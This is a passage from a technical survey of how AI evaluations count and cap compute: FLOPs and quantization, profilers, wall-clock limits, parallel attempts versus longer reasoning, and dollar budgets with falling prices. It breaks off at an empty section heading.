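Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its intermediate results, with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. The number of multiplications and additions stays roughly the same, but each one is faster and less exact. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the size of the weights in memory, so the earlier limit of about 48 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model on two H100s rises to about 95. Halving the precision also typically doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second, according to Erben and colleagues.

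It is harder to settle whether a less precise operation is worth less. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of training FLOPs, a model that uses 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one that uses 16-bit numbers, which supports counting the two equally. BitNet is a more extreme design, in which each weight takes a single bit and most multiplications disappear. From published energy figures, they calculate that a multiplication and addition together take 7.66 picojoules in an ordinary 16-bit model and 0.20 in BitNet. They suggest that the usual six operations per parameter and training token could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models.

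This lower figure really measures energy, because the number of operations does not fall by a factor of 38. The European Commission chose the simpler method of counting all operations equally, whatever their precision. Under that rule, a provider who quantizes a model gains speed but uses just as much of a FLOP budget. California's wording also avoids a loophole by including integer operations. Some quantized models run largely on integer arithmetic, which a strict count of floating-point operations would miss.

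Serving software can change a model's answers as well as its FLOPs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) describes a survey in which Pape and colleagues ran one model on five serving programs with the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by 16.6 percentage points, partly because of the programs' default settings and partly because of small numerical differences. The same model can therefore score noticeably differently with two providers, even at the same FLOP budget.

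### How recent papers count FLOPs

Some researchers calculate FLOPs from a formula. Bilal and colleagues, for example, multiply twice the parameter count by the tokens processed per call and the number of calls. They count text each time the scoring model reads it, so a cache would not lower their figure.

Others use a profiler, software that records the operations a program performs. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, study small networks that solve puzzles by updating an internal state many times, without writing out their reasoning. They log how often the program calls the network with each batch size, then replay one or two saved calls of each size under a profiler. The profiler, part of the neural-network library PyTorch, counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. They multiply each measurement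 by the number of calls of that size, add up the results, including those from failed attempts, and divide by the number of puzzles. By this measure, their method needed about 10 to 195 times fewer FLOPs than competing ways of spending extra computation on five of their six tasks, with higher accuracy.

The profiler mainly covers matrix multiplications. This should matter little for large language models, since Erben and colleagues say other operations make up a very small share of training compute. On a language-model server, a profiler like this would count rejected drafts but not cached text, because it records only the calls that run. Its result is therefore closer to executed FLOPs, whereas a formula usually gives design FLOPs. If a paper reports "FLOPs" without naming its method, the figure could be either.

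A profiler also needs access to the model. When Shi and colleagues compared their networks with language models, including commercial ones such as Claude Opus 5, they limited those models to 128,000 output tokens.

### Equal FLOPs, unequal speed

Systems with the same FLOPs can differ greatly in speed and memory use. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, an early and thorough account of this, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) compared models by parameter count, FLOPs and speed, and found that the ranking depended on the measure. A model that reuses layers looks efficient by parameter count but not by FLOPs, and the reverse is true of a mixture-of-experts model.

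FLOPs can also be a poor guide to speed. Among image models with similar FLOPs, a 48-layer network looked clearly better than a wider one with fewer layers. But when the researchers timed them, the wider network was not necessarily worse, because more of its operations could run at the same time. They also cite a technique that splits large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This can remove 75 percent of a network's FLOPs but make the network slower on graphics processors, which handle one large multiplication more efficiently than several small ones. *The Framework Tax* (2023) warns that FLOPs often fail to predict real-world efficiency, partly because they do not measure how much of the work can run in parallel.

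One of their examples is EfficientNets, a family of image models that researchers designed with an automated search that favoured low FLOPs. These models were among the most accurate for their FLOPs, but they ran more slowly than other families with a similar number of FLOPs. A FLOP cap would create the same incentive to reduce FLOPs even if memory traffic and waiting time increase, because it counts neither.

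Dehghani and colleagues found that the measures mostly agree within a single family of models, so the choice matters most when comparing different designs. They advise researchers to report every available measure. That works for publishing results, but enforcing a hard cap also requires a rule for when to stop the run.

### Whether a fixed accounting rule restores comparability

An evaluator could avoid most of these problems by counting design FLOPs under a published rule, such as 2N per token plus attention, without adjusting for caching, drafts or precision. Two servers running the same model and producing the same text would then get the same count, however busy they are.

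"No caching" needs a definition, though, because the figure of 2N per token already assumes that the server keeps the keys and values while the model writes an answer. Without them, the model would reprocess the whole text for every new token, and an answer of 100,000 tokens would mean processing about 5 billion tokens. If the rule allows caching within a call but not between calls, the 50-call agent uses 5.8 × 10^17 FLOPs, while a model that writes the same amount in one call uses 2.7 × 10^16. This rule would put an agent that often pauses to use a tool at a large disadvantage.

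A better rule would count each token once per task, and again only if the text before it has changed. Changing earlier text alters the keys and values of every later token, so even a server with a perfect cache would have to recompute them. When a harness replaces old turns with a summary, as AISI's did beyond 130,000 tokens, the summary and any text kept after it would count as new input. An evaluator with the full transcript can apply this rule without knowing what the server stored, and the count is close to the number of tokens an efficient server processes, excluding drafts from speculative decoding.

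This rule suits comparisons between models because it keeps the provider's engineering out of the result. For the same reason, it ignores some computation that uses chips and electricity, including rejected drafts and repeated prefill after a lost cache. It also counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one and leaves out memory traffic.

A regulator concerned with a data centre's total capacity would do better to measure the hardware. Erben and colleagues recommend this for training because it is simple, works with any technique and does not require developers to reveal their methods. It suits individual tasks poorly, since one chip serves many users at once and, as they note, its utilisation cannot be measured separately for each process. Hardware capacity is also an imperfect guide to how much work agents can do. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that agentic inference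 capacity had grown 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6 times.

Applying the accounting rule still requires facts about the model. A cap of 1.4 × 10^16 FLOPs stops the 70-billion-parameter model at about 100,000 tokens of continuous text if the rule ignores attention, but at about 63,000 if the rule counts it. For many closed models, outsiders know neither the design of the attention layers nor the number of parameters used per token. If their estimate of the parameter count is wrong by a factor of two, the budget is wrong by nearly as much, which is a larger error than the tokenizer differences described earlier for English and code. Even so, a FLOP estimate may reflect computation better than a plain token cap, which in effect treats all models as the same size. Evaluators who use such an estimate should publish the token counts and the assumed parameter count alongside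 the FLOPs, so that others can redo the calculation if the developer releases the real figures.

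## The case for wall-clock time, and what parallel work does to it

Whoever runs the harness can enforce a time limit with a clock, without the facts about a model that a FLOP count depends on or any figures from the provider. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build prediction models from tables of data, ends each run after 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds. A run that exceeds its limit counts as a timeout even if the agent has already saved an answer.

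Wall-clock time also includes the time an agent spends waiting for tools to run, which a token count omits. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes to find and operate a specialist scientific model. They limited time instead of steps because one step may be a quick file read and the next may train a model.

Examiners set time limits for people too, so a system's output over eight hours can be compared with what an engineer produces in a working day. Time limits also help with oversight. If a supervisor stops and reviews an agent every hour, the agent never acts unobserved for more than an hour, whatever its size or price. How much it can do in that hour depends on its speed and on how many copies of it are running.

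### What sets the speed

Splitting the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example across more chips shortens the time needed to read its weights. But the chips also have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and that takes longer with more chips.

Erdil gives a formula for short contexts that includes both effects. With n chips, the time per token is W/(nB) + 2Lrt(√n − 1), where W is the size of the weights, B is one chip's memory bandwidth, L is the number of layers, r is the number of exchanges per layer and t is the time a signal takes between two chips. The formula holds while the batch is small enough that the arithmetic takes no longer than reading the weights. The table uses this formula for the 70-billion-parameter model, with 80 layers, four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per signal.

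| H100 chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second | Chip time per token, relative to two chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 | 1 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 | 14 |

The model runs fastest on 26 chips, and adding more slows it down. Erdil estimates that doubling memory bandwidth reduces the time per token by 20 percent or less, because faster memory doesn't shorten the exchanges between chips. Bandwidth matters more at long contexts. With 100,000 tokens of context, Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, has to read 36 gigabytes of KV cache for every new token. Requests in a batch share one read of the weights, but each request's cache has to be read separately, so an agent tends to slow down as its history grows.

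Erdil's fuller model adds the time needed to move data between chips, which increases with batch size. A provider that wants more speed therefore has to run smaller batches, which raises the cost per token. To match the speeds and prices of 2024, Erdil had to assume that customers would pay about eight times as much per token for twice the speed. The speed an evaluator measures thus depends partly on how the provider chose to trade speed against cost.

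Engineering can also improve the whole trade-off between speed and price. In the same model, an efficient service for Llama 3 70B generates 83 tokens per second at $0.70 per million tokens with 16-bit weights, and 122 at $0.23 with 4-bit weights. Under a time limit, the 4-bit service generates 47 percent more tokens, but from a slightly less exact copy of Llama. In the 2024 data, services on Groq's specialised chips were two to three times as fast as the fastest on NVIDIA hardware.

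A time limit partly corrects for model size. Erdil finds that a dense model's speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. At the fastest 2024 speeds, Llama 3 8B would generate 1.44 million tokens in an hour and Llama 3 70B would generate 540,000. The larger model would still perform 3.3 times as many FLOPs as the smaller one, compared with almost nine times as many under equal token caps.

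### How far the same time limit is comparable

Other users' traffic can change measured times from one hour to the next. In *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs*, Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues (2023) found that sending more requests at once to an Anthropic model raised the time per request by up to a factor of two. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write code-checking tools, counts the time spent on model responses and tool use but not in recorded queues, which corrects for queueing but not for a slow server. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) used two kinds of AI chip and warns against comparing times between them, since memory, processors and storage also differed.

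Models given the same time limit can use very different numbers of tokens. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models 26 engineering tasks, each with a limit of between 4 and 18 hours. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6 percent using 211 million tokens per attempt, and GPT-6 Astra scored 44.2 percent using 89 million. Astra had the higher score at every token count its runs reached, so a cap of 89 million tokens or less would put Astra first instead of Fable 5.2. Astra also leads by 5 to 7 points when both models have an eighth of the time or less.

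Telling a model its time limit can change its score even if it never reaches the limit. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher with eight hours, even though 38 of the 48 runs with that limit finished within four hours. The model had paced itself to the deadline and stopped early when it was given four hours. This is a problem for *CheckerBench*, which applied limits of 10 to 50 minutes to runs that had already finished. An agent that knew it had 10 minutes might have planned its work differently.

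### An idealized runtime

Narayanan and colleagues tried to make times comparable by removing the provider's effect on them. Their idealized runtime is the time a request would take on specified chips and serving software with no other traffic. It equals the time to process the prompt plus (o − 1) × g, where o is the number of output tokens and g is the time to generate each token after the first.

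To find these values, they built each model with its published architecture but without its trained weights, which do not affect speed. They timed a few combinations of prompt and answer length and fitted a straight line to the results. On their own chips, the line explained more than 99.9 percent of the variation, and most models took under two hours to measure.

The correction can be large. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter davinci model has an idealized runtime of 81 seconds for a 1,000-token answer to a 512-token prompt on eight A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. OpenAI's service took about 30 seconds after the researchers filtered out delays from traffic. Davinci was among the models with the best trade-off between speed and accuracy by raw time, but not by idealized runtime. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI's serving software.

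They also proposed multiplying the runtime by the number of chips, because large models run on more of them. AI21's J1-Grande, with 17 billion parameters on one A100, would take 38 seconds for the same answer. Davinci takes about twice as long but uses 17 times as much chip time.

Idealized runtime works less well for newer models, for two reasons. Calculating it requires knowing the model's architecture, which is why Narayanan and colleagues left out ChatGPT and GPT-4. It also assumes that every output token takes equally long to generate, which was reasonable when davinci could take in only 2,048 tokens but is wrong for an agent with a context of 100,000. A more basic drawback is that idealized runtime is calculated from token counts, so it lacks the main advantage of measured time, which is that anyone with a clock can enforce a limit.

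### Sixty attempts in the same hour

Wall-clock time doesn't measure how many attempts run in parallel. Suppose a model solves a task in 5 percent of its one-hour attempts. If an operator starts 60 attempts at once, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent, so at least one succeeds about 95 percent of the time. The operator still waits one hour but uses 60 times as many tokens as a single attempt would.

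Sampling several attempts in parallel may hardly slow the server, because the attempts can share a batch. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) note in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* that elapsed time grows only modestly with the number of attempts. Beam search, which extends several partial answers together and keeps the most promising after each step, takes longer because the branches have to wait for one another. Huang and colleagues therefore penalise tokens and elapsed time separately when choosing a method for each question.

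The calculation assumes that every attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success. If the model always solves 5 percent of tasks and never solves the others, repetition adds nothing. Real models fall between these two cases.

The operator also has to recognise the correct answer. Picking one of the 60 answers at random gives the right one 5 percent of the time, the same as a single attempt. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, fails if the model makes the same mistake in 20 percent of attempts, because that mistake will appear about twelve times and the right answer about three. In best-of-N sampling, the operator uses a scoring model or a test to choose among N answers, and errors in the scoring or testing matter more as N grows. A test that passes every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones would pass about three of each here, so the operator would have an even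 chance of choosing a right one.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of repeated sampling. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, an openly available model solved 15.9 percent of problems with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. Software tests identified the successful repairs. On tasks without an automatic check, majority voting and scoring models stopped improving at several hundred samples, even though the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising.

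Current models still have difficulty choosing among parallel attempts. On 21 of the *OWE-Bench* tasks, Cole and colleagues selected the best of eight attempts using the test cases that the agents could see. This raised the score on hidden cases by 6.4 points over a random attempt, about half the gain from a perfect choice. On software tasks, it achieved only a third of the possible gain, partly because one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden ones. An operator limited only by time could therefore gain about six points by running eight copies, at eight times the price.

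A model can also combine results from parallel attempts. In *PaCoRe* (2026), a model starts many lines of reasoning at once, condenses each into a short message and uses the messages to begin another round. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 94.5 percent on a mathematics competition this way, using around two million tokens, compared with 93.2 percent for GPT-5. The elapsed time depends mainly on the number of rounds and the length of each line.

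*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models that direct groups of agents, measures this overlap by dividing the total time of all model and tool calls by the elapsed time. A ratio of 60 means that 60 hours of work were done in one hour. An evaluator who publishes this ratio with a time limit shows how much work ran in parallel, although the limit doesn't restrict it.

### Problems that need one step after another

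On some problems, extra copies running in parallel cannot replace extra time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem parallel if a circuit can solve it with width at most polynomial in the input size and depth, the number of stages that must follow one another, at most polynomial in the logarithm of the input size. It calls every other problem inherently serial, and assumes, as most complexity theorists do, that some problems solvable in polynomial time are inherently serial.

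The circuit value problem is the standard candidate for a problem that parallel work can't speed up much. The task is to find the output of a network of logic gates, given its inputs. Evaluating the gates in order is easy, but each gate may need the result of the one before. Any problem solvable in polynomial time can be converted efficiently into this one, so if it had a fast parallel solution, all the others would too.

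A language model's forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can solve only problems that can be solved in parallel. Writing out reasoning removes this restriction because each new token can build on the last. Running the same layers repeatedly before producing a token also removes it. Sixty separate attempts add no sequential steps, because none of them uses another's result.

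Many short attempts run in parallel can sometimes replace one long attempt, but it may take exponentially many. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Let Me Think!* for certain problems about whether points in a network are connected. In a simplified case, a route has 20 forks with two branches each, and every wrong branch soon reaches a dead end. A long attempt can turn back from each wrong branch, so it needs at most 20 short detours. An attempt too short to turn back must guess correctly 20 times, which happens about once in a million tries.

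These results describe the hardest cases of a problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases that come up in practice, or find an answer that is close enough. Only experiments can settle whether repairing software or answering a medical question needs long chains of steps.

### Longer reasoning against repeated sampling

In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck trained models to reason for a requested length. They report that majority voting over short attempts was almost always worse than one longer attempt with the same total number of tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for tasks with many dependent steps, where majority voting with as many tokens as a reasoning model would use improved results only marginally.

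*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for three small reasoning models. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, several parallel lines of reasoning were about 22 percent more accurate than one line that the researchers extended by prompting the model to wait and think more. The conflicting results probably come from how the researchers lengthened the reasoning, since prompting a model to continue past the point where it would stop works less well than training it to use the extra length.

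Runs that use the same number of tokens can also take different amounts of time. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight attempts without reasoning with one attempt with reasoning, and used visible tests to choose among the eight. On one set of programming problems, the eight attempts were within 0.2 percentage points of the single attempt in accuracy and took less than half the time. On another, the single attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and 1.64 times as fast. On a third, the eight attempts were 1.3 points more accurate and took a similar time. For short programming tasks with tests, neither approach has a general advantage.

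McFadyen and colleagues made the comparison for agents with very large budgets, between 5 and 30 million tokens per task. They compared one attempt that used the full budget with ten attempts that used a tenth each, and counted the ten as a success if any one succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
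| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Ten attempts look better than one long attempt on all five benchmarks, but this count assumes that someone can always pick out the right answer. The gains are largest on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where the models had no tools to check their answers. On the other three, splitting the budget helps only near its upper end, because shorter attempts often run out of budget before making much progress. The advantage also shrinks with newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt.

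Cole and colleagues dropped the assumption that the best run is always chosen. They ran two models on five engineering tasks, either once for the full time or twice for half the time each, and submitted whichever shorter run did better on the visible cases. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher, and would still have scored 3.4 points higher if the better of the two shorter runs had always been chosen.

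At equal compute, long runs now seem the better choice for extended engineering work, while repeated attempts remain competitive on short problems with a reliable test. But a time limit doesn't hold compute equal. An operator can run many full-length attempts in parallel, so even a modest gain from repetition is worthwhile for anyone who can pay for the extra runs.

### Pairs of limits that close the gap

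Limiting the number of chips as well as the time caps the total arithmetic. Two H100s can perform at most about 4 × 10^18 FLOPs in 2,000 seconds. The 100,000-token run in the earlier example uses only 1/280 of that, and an operator can fill the spare capacity with parallel attempts if they are short enough for their KV caches to fit in memory. The two limits together therefore prevent unlimited copying but still allow dozens of attempts. They suit an evaluator or regulator who controls the machines, but a customer of a hosted service shares its chips with other users and usually can't find out how many there are.

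Limiting both serial steps and total FLOPs closes more of the gap. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this distinction in terms of time and cost. A group of agents' elapsed time depends only on the critical path, the longest chain of calls that must wait for one another, whereas the cost adds up over every call. An evaluator can measure the critical path in output tokens instead of seconds, which removes the influence of chips, batches and traffic.

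Suppose the limits are 100,000 serial steps and 1.4 × 10^16 FLOPs, ignoring attention. The 70-billion-parameter model can then write one chain of 100,000 tokens, or 60 chains of about 1,670 tokens each. Sixty full-length chains would stay within the step limit but need 8.4 × 10^17 FLOPs, which is 60 times the FLOP limit. A smaller model could run several full-length chains, since each takes fewer FLOPs, but the step limit would still cap each chain at 100,000 tokens.

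To apply these limits, the evaluator needs the parameter count and a record of which calls waited for which. Models that repeat their layers need a different definition of a step, and the evaluator must still time any programs the agent starts. An outsider without this information can set rougher limits on elapsed time and total tokens across all copies. *Agent in a Bottle* does this, allowing 10 hours and 5 million weighted tokens. Output tokens count double there, so a single chain at 150 tokens per second would use up the token allowance in under five hours, and parallel copies would use it up sooner.

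## The case for dollars, and what changing prices do to it

Even together, limits on time and tokens leave out what an agent buys, such as paid web searches, rented processors or an hour of a specialist's time. A dollar budget can include all of these, because each has a price. It also limits spending, which is what most buyers care about, and it gives a large model's tokens more weight than a small one's without anyone needing to know the models' sizes.

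In 2024, leaderboards for agents mostly ranked them by accuracy alone. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argued that this rewards whoever pays for the most attempts. They retested three elaborate agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and compared them with a simple strategy. When a program failed the example tests, they asked the model again, up to five times, with a little more randomness each time. This was about as accurate as the best agent. Two of the agents cost over 50 percent more than the simple strategy, and the third cost over 50 times more. These ratios should hold when prices change, because nearly all the money went on calls to one model, GPT-4.

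Kapoor and colleagues also showed that other measures of cost can mislead buyers. Mistral promoted its mixture-of-experts models with a chart that used active parameters as a proxy for cost. The chart made Mixtral 8x7B appear to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 the hosting company Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral.

The best-known leaderboard that includes money is for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. It plots each system's score against its cost per task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting, which is far more than most people would charge to solve such a puzzle.

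### Comparing a system with a person

Dollars let us compare a model with a human expert, whose work can't usefully be measured in tokens or FLOPs. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) defines a model's cost-of-pass on a problem as C/R, where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, the model needs 1/R of them on average to succeed. A model that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 5 percent of the time has a cost-of-pass of $10. That is cheaper than an expert who charges $15 for the same answer, but if the model succeeded only 2 percent of the time, its cost-of-pass would be $25 and the expert would be cheaper.

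Erol and colleagues applied this to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. For each problem, they used the cost of the model or of a human expert, whichever was cheaper. The average cost of a correct answer was $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini, a reasoning model that costs more per token.

The formula leaves out the cost of checking answers, which can exceed the cost of producing them. Suppose an expert paid $60 an hour needs two minutes to check each attempt in the example above. Each attempt then costs $2.50 instead of $0.50, and a correct answer costs $50 instead of $10. Unlike a token budget, a dollar budget can include the expert's time.

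A single cost per answer also doesn't show how results change with the budget. On many open-ended tasks, agents achieve more than people with the first few dollars, but people keep improving as the budget grows. Some evaluators therefore measure an expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. If agents do better at every budget, there is no such limit, and evaluators can instead compare how much agents and people spend to reach a given score.

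These comparisons are fair only if spending includes experiments as well as inference. An agent asked to speed up a training program may write little text but test every idea on rented processors. If it uses $5 of tokens and $45 of processor time, a budget for inference alone leaves out 90% of the cost. A human researcher's salary may likewise be a small part of what a project costs.

### How fast prices fall

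Kapoor and colleagues advise against using dollars in research into which model designs work better, because prices fall over time and large developers have economies of scale. But when a company is choosing a product, they consider it an advantage that the results change with prices.

Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls. They collected archived price lists for April 2024 to November 2025 from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, always taking the cheapest provider. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark, according to records kept by the research group Epoch AI. This gave the cost of running the whole benchmark, so a model that charges less per token but writes more does not automatically look cheaper. They then fitted the equation

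log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time,

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the cost changes when the score stays the same. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

The cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 per year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 per year on AIME problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, was 4.7, but it rests on only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall. The rate also depended on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell by a factor of 1.7 per year for the lowest range of scores and 31 for the highest.

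Epoch AI had earlier found much faster declines, by factors of 9 to 900 per year across six benchmarks. That study covered April 2023 to March 2025 and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model to reach a given score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices imply a fall by a factor of about 27 per year, while Epoch AI's fitted trend gives 40. The figure of 900 deserves less weight. It matches the trend for GPT-4o's score on the same benchmark, which is based on four models released within seven months, so it assumes an unusually fast fall would have continued for a full year. Epoch AI doubts that the fastest declines will last.

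More recent evidence conflicts. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 per year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) cites an estimate of the same size for the cost of completing tasks, but found that the price per token fell much more slowly between January 2025 and July 2026. He combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability and estimated how prices changed for models of equal capability. In his main estimate, prices fell about 40 percent per year (a factor of 1.7). He found no fall from January to July 2026.

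Part of the disagreement comes from what each study averages. Zhu gives every model on sale the same weight, while Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues focus on the best value available. For a subset of 56 models in 2025, Zhu could weight prices by actual use on OpenRouter, and the weighted prices fell by a factor of about 22 a year. Zhu has cost-per-task data for too few of the cheapest models to test the figure of 13.

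Zhu followed the same models from month to month and found that their list prices fell by only 7 percent per year. Nearly all of the improvement in capability per dollar comes from new models that offer more at a similar price.

### What $10 buys after two years

The table shows the effect on a $10 cap if each measured rate continues for two years. The last column gives the amount needed at the start to buy what $10 buys after two years.

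| What stays the same | Annual fall in price | $10 after two years is worth |
|---|---|---|
| The model (Zhu) | 1.07 times | $11.50 |
| Capability, averaged over all models (Zhu) | 1.7 times | $28 |
| A low score on GPQA Diamond (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.7 times | $29 |
| A typical score on GPQA Diamond (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5.3 times | $280 |
| Performance, by the 2026 estimate (Epoch AI) | 13 times | $1,700 |
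| A high score on GPQA Diamond (Gundlach and colleagues) | 31 times | $9,600 |

A dollar cap is about as stable as a token cap if an evaluator keeps testing the same model. But if the question is what anyone can achieve for $10, that $10 will buy far more within two years, though nobody can predict whether it will be three times as much or several hundred times. A safety rule that assumes a dangerous task costs more than $10 could therefore go out of date quickly.

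The same cap can also become too tight. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-performing model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. If that continued, a test that costs $10 with today's best model would cost between $90 and $3,240 with the best model two years later. A fixed dollar cap would then stop the newest models early, even though reaching older levels of performance would take only a tiny fraction of the cap.

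A rising score under a fixed dollar cap also has several possible causes. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 per year of the price decline to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. An evaluator who sees only the score cannot tell whether models have improved or providers have cut their profit margins.

### Different prices at the same moment

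Even on a single day, a dollar doesn't buy the same amount of computation everywhere, and this affects how models rank. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which records accuracy and cost for agents, reports that on three of eight benchmarks, no other model beat Claude Opus 4.1 on both accuracy and token use. When dollars replaced tokens, that was true on only one benchmark.

Providers charge different rates for fresh input, cached input and output. Suppose a million tokens cost $1 as fresh input, $0.10 as cached input and $5 as output. The earlier agent, which writes 100,000 tokens in 50 calls and re-reads its history each time, then costs about $0.75 to run with the whole history cached and $2.95 with no cache. A $1 cap would let the cached run finish but stop the uncached one after 27 calls, although the task is the same. The uncached run costs about 4 times as much, a smaller gap than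 the roughly 21-fold difference in arithmetic calculated earlier.

Many providers also discount batch jobs, in which customers submit requests together and collect the results later. At half price, a $10 cap covers what would otherwise cost $20. Batching suits a test made up of separate questions, but an agent that needs each reply before making its next call might wait a long time at every step.

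Subscriptions have no price per task. If a company pays $200 a month for an agent, the average cost per task is $2 if it runs 100 tasks that month and $0.20 if it runs 1,000. Another task costs nothing until the company reaches the plan's usage limit. Setting a dollar cap per task therefore requires an assumed price, such as the list prices behind Anthropic's session cap.

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, usually has several prices because several companies host it. Even a single developer's model can have more than one. Zhu found a model with three prices at its release: the developer's discounted launch price, the standard price recorded by a marketplace, and the prices of resellers. Large customers may pay even less under private agreements. Some models are free for a time, probably as a promotion, and a dollar cap does not limit an agent that uses one.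 Gundlach and colleagues removed these models from their data.

People who run models on their own hardware have to work out the cost of a task from the cost of the machine. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) does this for a server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips. Its authors work for Lenovo, which sells such servers. They put the total cost at $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance, or about $0.38 per minute. The cost per token is the cost per second divided by the number of tokens the server generates per second. A million tokens would cost about $0.63 at 10,000 tokens per second and $6.30 at 1,000. An agent on a quiet server would therefore reach a dollar cap after a tenth as many tokens as the same agent on a busy one, unless the owner sets a price per token in advance.

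A dollar budget covers a second model or a paid tool without any special rule. But a company can lower its recorded cost without reducing the computation, by moving work to a subscription, a free service or a machine it already owns.

### Why reasoning costs more in dollars than in FLOPs

A calculation from October 2026 shows how far dollars and FLOPs can diverge for a single model. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model choose from a list of options, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning.

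| | Immediate answer | Up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | Up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning tokens | 0 | 711 | 1,822 |
| FLOPs per decision | 4.8 trillion | 11.1 trillion | 21.1 trillion |
| Estimated price per million decisions | $30 | $194 | $450 |
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 89.2% | 94.8% |

Reasoning multiplied the FLOPs by 2.3 to 4.4 and the price by 6.5 to 15. A budget that covers 1,000 immediate answers would cover about 230 answers with the longer reasoning if it were set in FLOPs, but only 67 if it were set in dollars.

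The difference arises because a model does about the same amount of arithmetic for a token whether it reads or writes it, but providers charge more for output. Li and Wagle assumed that output costs five times as much as input, and derived the input price from what hosts charge for larger models, so the exact increase in price is uncertain. If output costs four times as much as input, the longer reasoning multiplies the price by about 12 instead of 15.

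The higher price of output tokens has a technical basis. Memory speed limits decode, so an output token takes up more of a server's time than an input token. Dollars reflect this difference better than FLOPs do, but list prices track computation only loosely. Fireworks, a hosting company, charges $0.20 per million tokens for any dense model with 4 to 16 billion parameters that it does not list separately, although the largest of these performs four times as much arithmetic per token as the smallest.

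Dollars also allowed a comparison that FLOPs did not. With the longer reasoning, the small model was as accurate as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answering without reasoning, which scored 94.4 percent. Li and Wagle could not calculate the FLOPs for GPT-5.6 Sol, but at its October 2026 price it cost $2,477 per million decisions, 5.5 times as much as the small model. That was a promotional price, so the ratio could change when the promotion ended.

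### Keeping a dollar cap steady

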